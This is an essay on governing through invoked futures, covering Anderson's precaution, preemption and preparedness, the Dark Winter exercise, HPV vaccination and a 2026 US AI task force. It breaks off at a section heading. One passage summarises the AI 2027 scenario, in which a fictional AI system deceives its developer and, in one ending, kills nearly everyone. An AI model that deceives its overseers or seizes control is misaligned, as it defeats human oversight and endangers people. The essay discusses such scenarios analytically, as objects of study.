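# Governing through futures: preemption, precaution and the politics of anticipation

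## How a possible future becomes a reason to act now

Anticipatory action is action that people take now and justify by a future event. Governments do this when they cut carbon emissions to limit warming decades away, go to war to stop an attack that no one has yet launched, or stockpile vaccine against a virus that does not yet spread among people. Companies do it when they build a product early because they expect a rival to build it if they don't. An invoked future is the forecast, scenario or threat that someone cites as the reason for acting. Geographers, anthropologists and political theorists have studied how invoked futures come to influence present decisions, and who benefits from those decisions.

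In October 2026, for example, US President Donald Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force under Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal policy on artificial intelligence. Trump described its purpose as keeping America ahead in a technology "which many say is bigger than the Industrial Revolution" (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The Force adopted its charter on 15 October. According to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, that gave it 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities, so the report is due around 12 February 2027. At their first meeting, the members asked the president's science advisers to evaluate three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of AI models.

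The Standard's *White House AI task force will prevent 'overregulation'* (2026) reports that Clayton gave the Wall Street Journal his own reason, saying that "the risk of not being first is high" and that America's adversaries would add to the dangers if they got there first. The charter also commits the Force to plan for AI-enabled threats to society and to prevent "overregulation". Officials are therefore invoking at least three futures at once (a lost race, an attack and a stifled industry), and a measure against one can easily make another more likely.

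### AGI, superintelligence and compute

The name of the Force needs some care because the government's new term for AI has the same legal meaning as the old one. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) records that Trump signed an order on 29 September to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" across the executive branch. The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026), uses the definition of AI already in the US Code. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* (2026) summarises that definition as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set, which includes spam filters. Trump also asked his science adviser to propose a new statutory definition within 60 days, so the official meaning may change.

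Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at most cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them, and Business Today calls it a theoretical stage. Neither term has an agreed test. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) describes AGI as performing across varied domains "at or beyond human proficiency", a definition that could include machines others would call superintelligent. Business Today defines superintelligence as surpassing people in every domain, so a system that fell short in just one would not qualify. People also disagree about whether the machine has to match an average adult or a specialist in each field, and about whether physical work counts. The same machines can therefore fulfil a forecast of "AGI by 2030" under one definition but not another.

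This makes the official label ambiguous, because the urgency in Trump's announcement is about a technology that may come, while the review covers technology that companies already sell.

Compute means the chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI models. AGI forecasters watch it closely because developers have mostly made models more capable by using more compute. Unlike ideas, chips are physical goods that customs officers can stop at the border, so compute also gives governments something to act on.

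### A cause that has not happened

Ben Anderson's *Preemption, precaution, preparedness* (2010) starts from an apparent exception to the rule that causes normally come before their effects. In anticipatory action, "a future becomes cause and justification for some form of action" in the present, even though the event "has not and may never happen", a phrase Anderson takes from the political theorist Brian Massumi.

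For Anderson, the paradox is only apparent. An event that has not happened cannot move anybody, but a model, report, story or fear about it can, because these exist now. His full account concerns how people describe the future, make particular futures vivid and then act on them. An invoked future can therefore have effects even if it never arrives. If superintelligence never comes, the Force will still have met and reported, and the government will still have whatever powers or habits resulted.

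What moves an official to make a decision (its cause) can also differ from the reasons the official gives other people (its justification). A forecast can justify a decision without having caused it, and an outsider who hears only the official's speech cannot easily tell whether the forecast caused the decision.

Acting on the future is not suspect in itself, and Anderson rightly warns against "facile denunciation" of any such action. Someone who carries an umbrella acts on an event that may never happen. This isn't puzzling, because we have past experience of rain.

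### Risk, uncertainty and the missing record

The American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He defined risk as a chance that someone can measure, either by reasoning from equal possibilities, as with a fair die, or by counting past cases. His example of counting is a champagne maker who cannot predict which bottles will burst but knows that a nearly constant share will, and so enters the loss as a cost. Uncertainty applies when no group of similar cases exists, so a person can only form a judgement and then judge how far to trust it.

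Pandemics sit somewhere between the two. Influenza pandemics began in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, which suggests a chance of nearly 4 per cent in any year. With only four cases, that estimate is loose. If pandemics occur independently and at a constant rate, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 to about 10 per cent a year. The record also gives officials little help in predicting how many people the next pandemic will kill, which is what they most want to know, because the 1918 pandemic killed tens of millions and the 2009 one hundreds of thousands.

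For AGI the count is zero. There are no past arrivals from which to work out a rate, a date or a toll.

The lack of a record matters because of how officials weigh a costly measure. Suppose a measure costs *C* and would entirely prevent a loss *L* that otherwise occurs with probability *p*. On average it pays when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. If the loss is a thousand times the cost, the threshold is one in a thousand. An insurer with decades of house fires on file can tell whether the risk on a given street exceeds such a threshold. Without a record, one adviser may put the chance at one in a hundred and another at one in ten thousand. On the first guess the measure returns ten times its cost, on the second a tenth of it, and neither adviser can show the other to be wrong. The threshold also falls as the imagined loss grows, so if someone describes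 a large enough catastrophe, nearly any guess above zero will exceed it.

Many economists and statisticians reject Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. In the view Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage developed, a probability is a degree of belief, and anyone who would take a bet at some odds already has one. Forecasters put percentages on one-off events such as elections and coups, and others can score their accuracy over many questions. The critics are right that uncertainty does not make numbers impossible or useless. But how much to trust a number then depends on the forecaster's track record, and a good score on next year's elections is weak evidence of skill at predicting an unprecedented machine.

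Anderson distinguishes a future that people don't yet know enough to predict from one that no amount of knowledge could settle, which he calls indeterminate. He finds that officials making policy on terrorism, epidemics and abrupt climate change increasingly treat the future as indeterminate. They pay less attention to what is likely based on past frequencies and more to what could conceivably happen, even if it is very improbable.

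### One virus, three responses

Anderson distinguishes three ways of acting on such a future. All three could be used against, for example, a new strain of bird flu that kills poultry and might become able to spread between people.

Precaution means halting or limiting an identified process before its harm becomes irreversible, without waiting for proof. For example, officials close live-poultry markets where a bird flu strain has turned up, though no one has shown that it can spread among humans. Preemption means intervening before a threat has taken definite form, often by starting something new, as when virologists build a variant that has not yet appeared in nature so that a vaccine will be ready for it. Preparedness means building the capacity to absorb an event and recover from it, without trying to prevent it. Hospitals, for instance, store masks, rehearse a surge of patients and plan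 how to run with a third of their staff at home.

Anderson lists the creation of new viruses for disease control, as in the laboratory example, among his instances of preemption. Each response harms different people if it goes wrong. Closing the markets ruins traders over a strain that may never spread widely. The virologists' laboratory now holds a dangerous virus that would not otherwise exist. Stockpiles do little for the people who catch the disease first.

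Governments can pursue preemption, precaution and preparedness at once, and some measures are hard to classify. Anderson describes Western states culling birds abroad to "prepare" for avian flu, yet by his own definitions a cull that halts an identified infection looks more like precaution. Clayton's proposal is easier to classify. He wants to meet the dangers of a technology by building it before an adversary does, which broadly fits preemption.

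### Securitisation

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, offers one explanation of how a speaker gets an audience to accept a burdensome measure when there is no record to point to. They treat security as something people do with words, and call the process securitisation. The three are the scholars most associated with the Copenhagen School of security studies, named after the peace research institute in that city.

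Securitisation has four parts. A speaker, usually someone with authority, declares that some object, such as a state, a nation's identity, an economy or an ecosystem, faces a threat to its survival. The speaker claims on that ground a right to exceptional measures outside the normal rules of politics, such as secrecy or a suspended procedure. An audience then accepts or refuses the claim. Until the audience accepts, there has only been a "securitising move". The exceptional measure need not actually follow, as long as acceptance gives the speaker a platform from which such a measure would look legitimate.

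The theory is about what declaring a threat allows the speaker to do, and it deliberately leaves out whether the threat is real. This makes it useful for comparing alarms about quite different things, but it also means that nobody can use it to tell a true alarm from a false one.

Four days before Trump announced the Force, Clayton, the head of American intelligence, told CNBC that "super intelligence is a national security issue", according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). The threat was to America's lead and, behind it, the safety of Americans. He was addressing the viewers of a business programme and, beyond them, the public and Congress. But he proposed no exceptional measure. He said that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws could deal with the harms of AI, and he used the security claim to argue against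 a pause in development. In the Copenhagen School's terms this was at most a securitising move, and a peculiar one, since he invoked national security in favour of letting an industry carry on.

Audiences sometimes reject warnings about future threats. American officials present Europe's reliance on Chinese AI hardware as a security threat, and Max argues that their success depends on whether European firms, publics and policymakers give that warning more weight than their own commercial interests and their good experience of the products. Buyers of this hardware can check the warning against their experience. Nobody has any experience of superintelligence, so people who hear warnings about it have to rely largely on their trust in the speaker.

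### Where the sides part

Much of the disagreement about governing through futures is over whether forecasts change officials' decisions or only justify decisions already made. Anderson notes that a vivid future need not lead to action; apocalyptic pictures of climate change may leave people apathetic. Governments also sometimes do what they already wanted and pick a forecast that supports it. There is some evidence for each reading in the case of the Force. Clayton had rejected a pause before the review began. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reported that Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, asked whether the exercise would produce concrete protections or only public relations. But the charter reportedly also has members examine whether AI laboratories should be legally required to report security breaches to the government, which would be a new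 burden on companies whose growth Trump has promised not to stifle. To judge whether a forecast influenced such a measure, one has to ask what the government would have done without it.

A forecast with a date and a definition can be publicly shown to be wrong. "The risk of not being first is high" has neither, so it is hard to say what observation would count against it. Successful action also removes the evidence of whether the threat was real. If officials close the markets and no pandemic follows, it may be unclear whether they prevented one or none was coming.

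Anderson gives a reason to expect that exceptional measures will not end. If people believe that disaster is always incubating somewhere in the present, dealing with one threat leaves them waiting for the next, and anticipatory action becomes permanent. The Force has 120 days, but the government may extend its work or transfer its functions to an agency, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* (2026). Permanence is not always worse, since an agency backed by statute may be easier to hold to account than a temporary committee. Lori Trahan, another Democratic critic, complained that the Force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

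Anderson asks of any anticipatory measure which lives it protects, who decides, and which lives it abandons. Hindustan Times, citing the Journal, reported officials as saying that the Force will leave risk management mainly to the AI industry, and the leading companies clearly benefit from a policy that rules out a pause. The public seems less keen. In a Quinnipiac University poll cited by Hindustan Times, 71 per cent wanted stricter guardrails on AI and 73 per cent would oppose a new data centre in their community. If someone benefits from a forecast, that is a reason to examine it more closely, but it does not settle whether the forecast is true. Vaccine makers profit from pandemic warnings, and some of those warnings have been correct.

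## Ben Anderson's account: how futures are described, made vivid and acted on

Anderson, a geographer at Durham University, wrote his 2010 paper to give researchers terms he thought they lacked for what happens when people act on an event that has not occurred. He separates three things that are usually combined in speeches about a coming disaster. A style is a set of statements about what kind of thing the future is. A practice gives content to a particular future through a number, a story or a rehearsal. A logic is a way of intervening now and justifying it. Separating them is useful because a government can have one without the others. For example, it may commission a frightening scenario and do nothing, or act on a threat that nobody has described in any detail.

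### Disasters already growing in the present

Anderson studies North American and western European states, concentrating on terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001, diseases that cross between animals and people, and climate change. Officials present all three as threats that could irreversibly change the conditions of life. Their sources are hard to identify, since a terrorist looks like everyone else and a virus may be spreading among birds that look healthy. Because officials assume the disaster is already incubating, they watch for early signs, such as a warming ocean or a person's apparent "radicalisation".

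This rests on a picture of modern life as a mass of connections that do good and harm at once. The flights that carry trade also carry infections, and the movement of people and goods that makes countries rich also produces emissions that warm the climate. A government can't simply cut these connections, because they are much of what it wants to protect. Anderson thinks this gives liberal governments two attitudes to uncertainty. They want to avoid bad surprises, but they also want the unplanned inventions and new businesses that an open future allows.

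Anderson mentions finance capital and globalisation as possible causes of this outlook, but he is wary of treating it as merely their by-product. His evidence comes mainly from other scholars' studies of official language. He does not count how often officials talk like this, so his paper is more useful for recognising such talk than for judging how common it is.

### Styles: judgement, statistics and surprise

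Anderson describes two older styles. In the first, a prudent ruler uses good judgement to guard against bad luck. In the second, statisticians infer what is likely from how often things have happened before, as insurers do with house fires. He argues that a third style, which treats the future as a surprise, now supplements both. He calls it "premediation", a word he borrows from the media scholar Richard Grusin.

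Officials who expect a surprise collect many possible futures instead of making one firm prediction, and they never finish, because events may always unfold in another way.

Anderson says that such statements are circular, because they describe how past, present and future are related and also authenticate that description. If officials say that the next attack will be unlike any before it, and someone objects that no such attack has ever happened, the officials can reply that they predicted something unprecedented. An attack of a familiar kind would be slight evidence against their claim, but they could still say that the one after it will be different.

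### Calculating a future

Officials need something more definite to act on than the claim that the future will be surprising. Practices produce the graphs, pictures and feelings of alarm that stand in for the future event. Anderson sorts these practices into calculating, imagining and performing, and gives an example of each.

Anderson's example of calculating is a model of infectious disease from Risk Management Solutions, a company that sells catastrophe models to insurers. The model generates about 2,000 possible pandemics, which differ in how infectious and lethal the virus is, where and when the outbreak starts, how long it lasts and what countermeasures people take. The company estimates losses across the whole set and presents them as maps, timelines and curves.

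If each simulated pandemic *i* has a yearly rate *r*ᵢ and would cause a loss *L*ᵢ, the average annual loss is the sum of *r*ᵢ × *L*ᵢ over all the pandemics. The exceedance curve gives, for any loss *x*, the chance that the loss in a year exceeds *x*. When the rates are small, that chance is roughly the sum of *r*ᵢ over the pandemics with losses above *x*.

Take an invented model with only three pandemics:

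| Expected frequency | Loss | Contribution to average annual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 50 years | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Once in 200 years | $10 billion | $50 million |
| Once in 1,000 years | $100 billion | $100 million |

The average annual loss is $170 million, and the chance of losing more than $5 billion in a given year is about 0.6 per cent. The rarest pandemic accounts for well over half of the average. If the modeller had instead assumed that it occurs once in 500 years, the average would rise to $270 million, and it would be hard to tell from a century of records which estimate was better.

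Anderson draws attention to two effects of such a model. It puts unlike things on one scale, so that a week's lost output and a death many years later enter the same total. It also separates a pandemic into parts, so that a reader can see how much each feature of the virus adds to the damage. The model still uses past frequencies, since the company builds its imaginary pandemics from virology, surveillance data and case studies of real ones. It therefore combines the style of surprise with the style of statistics.

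### Imagining a future

Anderson's example of imagining is a study of "intelligent infrastructures" by Foresight, a British government unit that looks at long-term change. The study describes four imagined versions of Britain after climate change, called Perpetual Motion, Urban Colonies, Tribal Trading and Good Intentions. In Tribal Trading, a series of extreme climatic events has emptied the cities, and people live in clustered rural communities.

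Each scenario opens with an artist's impression and then gives a dated history from 2005 to 2055 of how Britain got there. A longer narrative follows, with short stories about people living in that world. The writers repeatedly warned readers not to treat any one scenario as a prediction, and wanted them to use the four together to stimulate thought.

The result is a range of things that a planner now regards as possible. Foresight then spent a year taking the scenarios to workshops, including some with retail and logistics businesses. Anderson says the scenarios had practical value in this work, but he names no road, railway or budget that changed because of them. His example therefore shows how officials circulate an imagined future, but gives much less evidence about whether it altered a decision.

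### Performing a future: Dark Winter

His example of performing, an exercise called Dark Winter, had a much more visible effect. On 22 and 23 June 2001, at Andrews Air Force Base near Washington, former senior officials played the US National Security Council in a simulated smallpox attack. The exercise's organisers included the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense Studies and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

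Sam Nunn, a former senator, played the president, and James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, played the CIA director. Journalists questioned the president at a mock press conference. The Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*, the organisers' own page, gives 60 observers, while Lakoff's *Unprepared*, a book on global health and emergencies, gives more than a hundred.

The players held three meetings that covered about two weeks of the imagined outbreak. At the start they learned of cases in Oklahoma City. The country had 12 million doses of vaccine for 275 million people. Between meetings the disease spread, and simulated news broadcasts showed dying patients and riots at vaccination sites. The players argued over whether the president could take control of the National Guard from state governors. When the exercise ended, the vaccine had run out and no more was due for at least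 four weeks.

The designers' choices produced this result. Lakoff reports that they studied 34 European smallpox outbreaks between 1958 and 1973, in which the rate of transmission varied widely. They chose the Yugoslav outbreak of 1972 as their model because its rate would produce a cascading crisis, although it was not the most likely rate. He adds that no decision available to the players could have averted disaster.

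O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby, who designed the exercise, credit the players with a little more power. They say in *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (2002) that key decisions affected how the exercise developed and ended. Both accounts can be true if the players could change the course of the disaster but not stop it.

The number of people each case infects matters a great deal. Nunn told Congress that each victim "can infect ten to twenty others". Raymond Gani and Steve Leach, in *Transmission potential of smallpox in contemporary populations* (2001), estimated between 3.5 and 6 for a population with little immunity. If an outbreak starts with 20 cases and nobody tries to control it, the third round of infection has 20,000 new cases if each case infects ten people, and 2,500 if each infects five. In the real Yugoslav outbreak, as Nunn told the committee, the authorities stopped the disease in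 its fourth wave with quarantines and 18 million vaccinations.

The exercise was still legitimate. A fire brigade that wants to know whether its hoses reach the top floor is right to practise on a fire there. The exercise supports the claim that if such an attack came, the country would be short of vaccine and unsure who was in charge, but it isn't evidence that an attack is likely. Donald Henderson, who had led the eradication of smallpox and founded the Hopkins centre, thought an attack was unlikely but would be catastrophic.

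### From the exercise to Congress

On 23 July 2001, a month after the exercise, participants testified at a House hearing on biological attack. Nunn described his experience playing the president and told the committee that "our lack of preparation is a real emergency". He asked for measures including a full national stockpile of medicines, plans for a surge of hospital patients and more such exercises.

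Lakoff writes that a video of the simulated outbreak also reached the committee. The chairman said he felt as though he had been in the middle of a film, and that he had asked his staff how the government finally got the disease under control. They told him it had not. Vice President Dick Cheney also received a briefing.

Following Lakoff's earlier work, Anderson identifies two effects of Dark Winter. First, it gave influential people direct experience of a weakness, which they could then report as witnesses. A former senator, for example, could tell a committee what it was like to run out of vaccine in the exercise, rather than only cite figures on the shortage. Second, it drew attention to bioterrorism and made it seem urgent.

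It is harder to say whether the exercise changed policy. Federal money for biodefence rose quickly in the early 2000s and paid for, among other things, a national programme of preparedness exercises. But some of the measures already existed, and Nunn credited the Clinton administration with starting a stockpile and signing a contract for new smallpox vaccine. The attacks of 11 September and the anthrax letters that followed within weeks, killing five people, would probably have brought much of the money even without the exercise. Dark Winter may have done more to shape what officials asked for than to persuade them to spend.

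In *Security and the Future*, Anderson (2010) studies a RAND Corporation exercise about a nuclear explosion at Long Beach, California, and finds a procedure common to such exercises. Organisers name a hypothetically possible event, divide it into phases from the first shock to the recovery, and have people act out the consequences. He argues that the danger this adds to the present then drives the extension of security measures. Dark Winter shows this sequence, since one lesson participants drew was that the country needed more exercises.

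### Logics: three ways to intervene

Anderson calls precaution, preemption and preparedness "logics". He avoids the usual words "doctrine" and "principle" because they suggest a script that exists apart from any case, whereas officials rework these ways of acting each time they use them. He also names other logics, including deterrence and insurance. His table, given here in slightly simpler words, distinguishes the first three as follows.

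| | Precaution | Preemption | Preparedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage of intervention | After someone has identified a threat and before its damage becomes irreversible | Before a definite threat has formed | While the effects of an event are spreading |
| Kind of uncertainty | A named possible future | A potential future with high impact and low probability | A generic "as if" future |
| Mode of action | Constrain or halt a process from outside it | Enter the conditions in which a threat would form, and create something there | Develop the ability to respond after the event |
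| Examples | Moratoriums on new technologies, cuts in emissions, new counterterrorism laws | Preemptive war, geoengineering, new viruses made for disease control | Emergency planning, resilience, protection of critical infrastructure |

Under preparedness, officials build the ability to respond before an event but use it afterwards. The future is "generic" because the same evacuation centre will serve for a flood, a bomb or a chemical leak, and officials don't have to predict which will happen.

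In Anderson's account, precaution raises a question of proportion, because officials must weigh what the threat could become against the cost of acting. His example is carbon offsets, in which someone who emits carbon in one place pays for a reduction elsewhere. He counts offsets as precaution because buyers and sellers act on a process that scientists have already identified, before it passes a point of no return. (Whether a given offset really reduces emissions is another matter.)

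Anderson's example of preemption is the American National Security Strategy of 2002, which called for action against "emerging threats before they are fully formed". The invasion of Iraq followed in 2003, and the war produced new threats and new markets for private security firms. Anderson writes that within the logic of preemption such consequences are neither failures nor successes. Because this logic rules out inaction, some unintended effects are unavoidable, and they may turn out to be opportunities.

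Some supporters of the war may have reasoned this way, but others don't have to accept that reasoning. American officials said they were removing weapons of mass destruction and making Americans safer. Anyone can judge the invasion by those aims, and inspectors found no stockpiles of such weapons.

Anderson's example of preparedness is Britain after the Civil Contingencies Act of 2004, which followed a fuel crisis and an epidemic of foot-and-mouth disease among livestock. Public bodies planned rest centres and emergency medical centres. Companies kept spare communication systems in anonymous industrial units so they could keep working after an attack.

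### Which lives the action protects

Anderson warns against blanket denunciation and also rejects the complaint that planning for the future takes away its openness. He answers that the planners in his examples already assume the future is open, and plan because it is open.

Anderson's own test is which lives a measure protects and which it abandons, and he applies it to an example of each logic. He thinks offsets save an economy of continual growth, and that richer countries usually go on emitting while poorer ones make the cuts. He argues that the Iraq war moved the danger of catastrophe away from people in peaceful, wealthy states and onto Iraqis.

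The British case fits less well. The rest centres are meant to care for everyone, whatever their legal status, and Anderson names no one they abandon. He writes that protecting some forms of life means "potentially" abandoning others, and the qualification is needed. Preparedness can be unfair, for example if a bank has a spare office and a care home has none, but a critic has to show this in each case.

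His question also leaves out the people who would suffer if nobody acted. A measure may harm thousands of people and still save more. Anderson's scheme helps identify the people harmed, but judging whether the measure was justified also requires estimating how likely the threat was and considering what else the government could have done.

### Where the categories blur

Anderson calls the war on terror the most prominent case of preemption, but his table puts new counterterrorism laws under precaution. Claudia Aradau and Rens van Munster analyse the war on terror as a kind of precaution in *Governing Terrorism Through Risk* (2007). In *Precaution, Preemption* (2009), de Goede and Randalls compare terrorism with climate change and say that the two ideas share a history in which they are "not easily separable". They also warn that visions of total catastrophe can shut down political debate,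 whichever label officials use.

One difficulty is that the same case can fall under different columns of the table, depending on which row we use. Before the Iraq war, American officials claimed to know of actual weapons programmes. If we believe them, they had identified a threat and acted before it was too late, which is precaution by the stage of intervention. But they did so by starting a war, which is preemption by the mode of action. Geoengineering has the same problem, because people propose it as a remedy for warming that has already begun, and Anderson concedes as much.

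Where the rows conflict, the mode of action is the better guide. Outsiders can see what a government did, but the threat's stage depends on how officials described it, and they have reasons to make it sound definite. By this test, a law that bans an existing armed group is precaution, because it restricts something already there. A programme in which undercover agents enter a community and draw out possible plotters looks more like preemption. The entry "New counterterrorism laws" is therefore too broad for one column.

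Calling a war precautionary also associates it with a respected principle that people connect with banning dangerous chemicals, and may let the speaker avoid the question of what the war will cause.

### AGI as a number, a story and a game

Anderson's 2010 paper doesn't deal with AGI, but people make AGI vivid in all three of the ways he describes.

The best-known calculation comes from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues published it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then gave the same tasks to successive AI models. For each model, they fitted a curve showing how its success rate fell as tasks took people longer. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeded half the time.

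For the best model of early 2025 this was about an hour, and it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Getting from one hour to a working month, about 167 hours, takes a little over seven doublings. That would take a bit more than four years at seven months per doubling, or about two and a half years at four months, a pace the researchers thought possible for the most recent models. METR has since revised its tasks and estimates.

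Like the insurance model, the trend puts many different activities on one scale, in this case hours of human work. But it belongs to the older statistical style, because the researchers extend a line through past measurements and do not treat the future as a surprise. Nobody has a record of AGI arriving, but there are records of AI models getting better at certain tasks. To get from the line to a date for AGI, a forecaster must add a claim about what length of task would count as AGI and whether software tasks are representative of other work.

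AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-writers published in April 2025, describes an imagined future. An invented American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research, China steals one of its models, and the company finds signs that its newest system is deceiving it. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company races on and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control of AI, though only a few of them hold it.

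The Foresight writers offered four futures and warned against choosing one. In AI 2027, Kokotajlo and his co-writers told a single story, month by month, up to the point where it divides, and called it their "best guess". This makes the scenario easier to test, and forecasters have begun to grade it. It may also make the scenario more persuasive than the evidence warrants, because readers remember the theft and the deception and may forget that neither is certain. If five steps in a story each have a 70 per cent chance, given the steps before, the whole story has about a 17 per cent chance.

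Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read it. This shows that the story reached a senior official, but not that he acted on it.

Other exercises cover AI "takeoff", a rapid climb from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In one called Intelligence Rising, players lead governments and technology companies that compete to develop powerful AI. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues drew on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. They reported that races were destabilising and that cooperation between countries was crucial to avoiding catastrophe.

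Those findings are about how people behave once they are told that powerful AI is coming, and the game can't show that it is. Dark Winter's designers chose a severe case from 34 real outbreaks, but designers of takeoff exercises have no past takeoffs to choose from, so they have to assume how fast AI progresses in the game.

These practices also influence one another. AI 2027 used METR's trend in estimating its dates, and its preparation included about 25 tabletop exercises. Someone who encounters the trend, the story and a game may think three independent sources agree, when they share some assumptions.

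### When the future is boring

A performance can also fail. In the abstract of a conference lecture, which appears in Mid Sweden University's *Ben Anderson*, Anderson recalls a live pandemic exercise in which the scenario did not move people and something like boredom spread among the participants. He argues that scenarios and exercises were invented in response to this problem of unmoved audiences.

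Anderson and Adey (2011), in *Affect and Security*, reject the idea of a general "culture of fear", and with it the common criticism that governments rule by keeping the public afraid. They observed British emergency exercises and interviewed planners. In the exercises they found a sense of an interval, the time after something has happened and before it becomes a disaster, when action can still help. Anderson (2015), in *Boredom, excitement and other security affects*, similarly argues that fear and anxiety are only some of the feelings that security measures produce. His work with Adey and Stephen Graham on emergencies likewise treats the suspension of normal law as only one way of governing them.

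Boredom with climate change also has consequences. Anderson (2023), in *Boredom and the politics of climate change*, distinguishes it from denying climate change and from accepting it but putting off action. For a bored person, the demand to act stops mattering for a while, and life with fossil fuels goes on. Anderson admits that this is speculation and that little is known about how common such boredom is.

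The evidence on exercises is also skewed, because organisers have much more reason to publicise one that leads to testimony before Congress than one that failed to engage its participants. Dark Winter shows what staging a future can achieve with the right audience, but it is probably a poor guide to most exercises.

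## Duty, fear and threats that cannot be disproved: Adams, Murphy, Clarke and Massumi

Anderson's evidence comes mostly from officials, planners and the people they invite to exercises. Vincanne Adams, a medical anthropologist, Michelle Murphy, a historian of science, and Adele Clarke, a sociologist, asked what is demanded of everyone else when someone invokes a future. In *Anticipation: Technoscience, life, affect, temporality* (2009), they treat anticipation as a duty, a mood and a way of knowing.

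Anticipation involves a duty to find out what may go wrong and do something about it in good time. It is also a mood of hope and dread about things that have not happened, and people can live in it for years. As a way of knowing, it gives a forecast authority before the event, so anyone who wants to wait for proof looks careless. Someone who finds a pandemic exercise dull, as some of Anderson's participants did, does not share the mood but probably still feels a duty to attend.

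Adams, Murphy and Clarke's main claim is that under what they call an anticipatory regime, people must respond to the future even though it is uncertain, and that this obligation changes how they live now even if that future never comes.

### Five dimensions

They divide anticipation into five dimensions: injunction, abduction, optimization, preparedness and possibility.

Injunction is the moral demand to learn about one's uncertain future and take a position on it. A woman whose mother had breast cancer can now take a test for inherited mutations that raise her own risk. Before the test existed, she would have lived with not knowing. Now declining it is a decision, and she may feel she owes her daughters an explanation.

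Abduction is the philosopher Charles Peirce's term for reasoning from a puzzling observation to a guess that would explain it. Adams and her co-authors use it for moving back and forth between past, present and future. The designers of Dark Winter did this when they took an outbreak from 1972, imagined it in Oklahoma and then listed what American hospitals lacked in 2001.

Optimization is the responsibility to secure the best possible future, not just to avoid a bad one. Some parents pay a private bank to store blood from a newborn's umbilical cord, in case the child later needs its stem cells. In 2007 the American Academy of Pediatrics discouraged storing cord blood as "biological insurance", citing estimates of the chance of use ranging from one in 1,000 to less than one in 200,000. Parents who know the odds may still pay, because the bank offers them the feeling of having done everything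 they could.

In this account, preparedness is a state of mind as well as the public capacity to cope with an event. In February 2003, American officials advised households to keep plastic sheeting and duct tape in case of a chemical attack, and some shops sold out. The tape may not have offered much protection, but people who bought it had begun to think of their living rooms as shelters.

Possibility is hope that keeps rising, especially hope in science. In 2004 Californians voted to borrow $3 billion for stem-cell research after a campaign that featured patients with diabetes and Parkinson's disease. The state soon issued the bonds, although the cures did not exist.

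These five are aspects of one attitude, so a single case can show all of them. Adams, Murphy and Clarke offer a vocabulary for describing this attitude, but they don't measure how common it is or whether people felt it less in the 1950s, for example, when American schoolchildren practised hiding under their desks in case of nuclear attack.

### A vaccine for eleven-year-olds

One of their cases is the vaccine against human papillomavirus, or HPV, a common sexually transmitted virus that causes nearly all cervical cancer. In June 2006 US regulators approved the first such vaccine, Merck's Gardasil, for girls and women aged 9 to 26. Government advisers recommended it for all girls aged 11 or 12.

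A girl offered the HPV vaccine at 11 or 12 usually does not have the virus, and if she later catches it, her body will most likely clear it within two years. The median age at diagnosis of cervical cancer is about 50. The vaccine therefore asks a family to act against a disease that the girl will probably never have and that, if she does, would typically be diagnosed nearly forty years later. Adams, Murphy and Clarke argue that the possibility of this cancer makes girlhood a target for medical intervention. Parents have to think about a child's future sex life, doctors gain a new reason to see her, and a company gains healthy customers.

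Rough arithmetic shows how a small risk becomes a general duty. An American woman's lifetime risk of cervical cancer was then about 0.7 per cent, and the vaccine targeted virus types that cause about 70 per cent of cases. If protection were complete and lasted for life, vaccination would prevent one cancer for every 200 girls or so. It would not prevent cervical cancer in the other 199, though some would avoid genital warts or treatment for precancerous growths. Nobody can tell in advance which girl's cancer would be prevented, so the recommendation covers them all.

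Gardasil's sales grew quickly, reaching about $1.5 billion in 2007, when three doses cost $360 at Merck's list price. Merck's advertisements, in which girls declared that they would be "one less" victim of the disease, are a fair example of the injunction. The company also lobbied states to require the vaccine for school. In February 2007 Governor Rick Perry of Texas, whose former chief of staff was a lobbyist for Merck, ordered that requirement for girls entering sixth grade. The Texas legislature overturned the order within months, and Merck stopped lobbying for such laws.

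Regulators also relied on abduction. Merck's trials had shown that the vaccine prevented precancerous growths, but showing that it prevented cancer would have taken decades, so regulators inferred protection against cancer from the results on growths.

They reasoned correctly. Jiayao Lei and colleagues, in *HPV Vaccination and the Risk of Invasive Cervical Cancer* (2020), followed nearly 1.7 million Swedish girls and women and found that those vaccinated before 17 had 88 per cent fewer cervical cancers than the unvaccinated. In England, Milena Falcaro and colleagues (2021) found a fall of 87 per cent among women offered a vaccine at 12 or 13. Neither study was a randomised trial, but they used different methods in different countries and found almost the same reduction.

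A company profited from a fear of the future, a government tried to turn that fear into an obligation, and the fear was justified. Adams, Murphy and Clarke did not claim that the vaccine would fail, and one part of their criticism, that the duty fell on girls alone, has held up well. HPV also causes cancers of the throat, anus and penis, and boys pass it on. But American regulators did not approve the vaccine for boys until 2009, and routine vaccination for them came two years later.

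### The flour at Montreal airport

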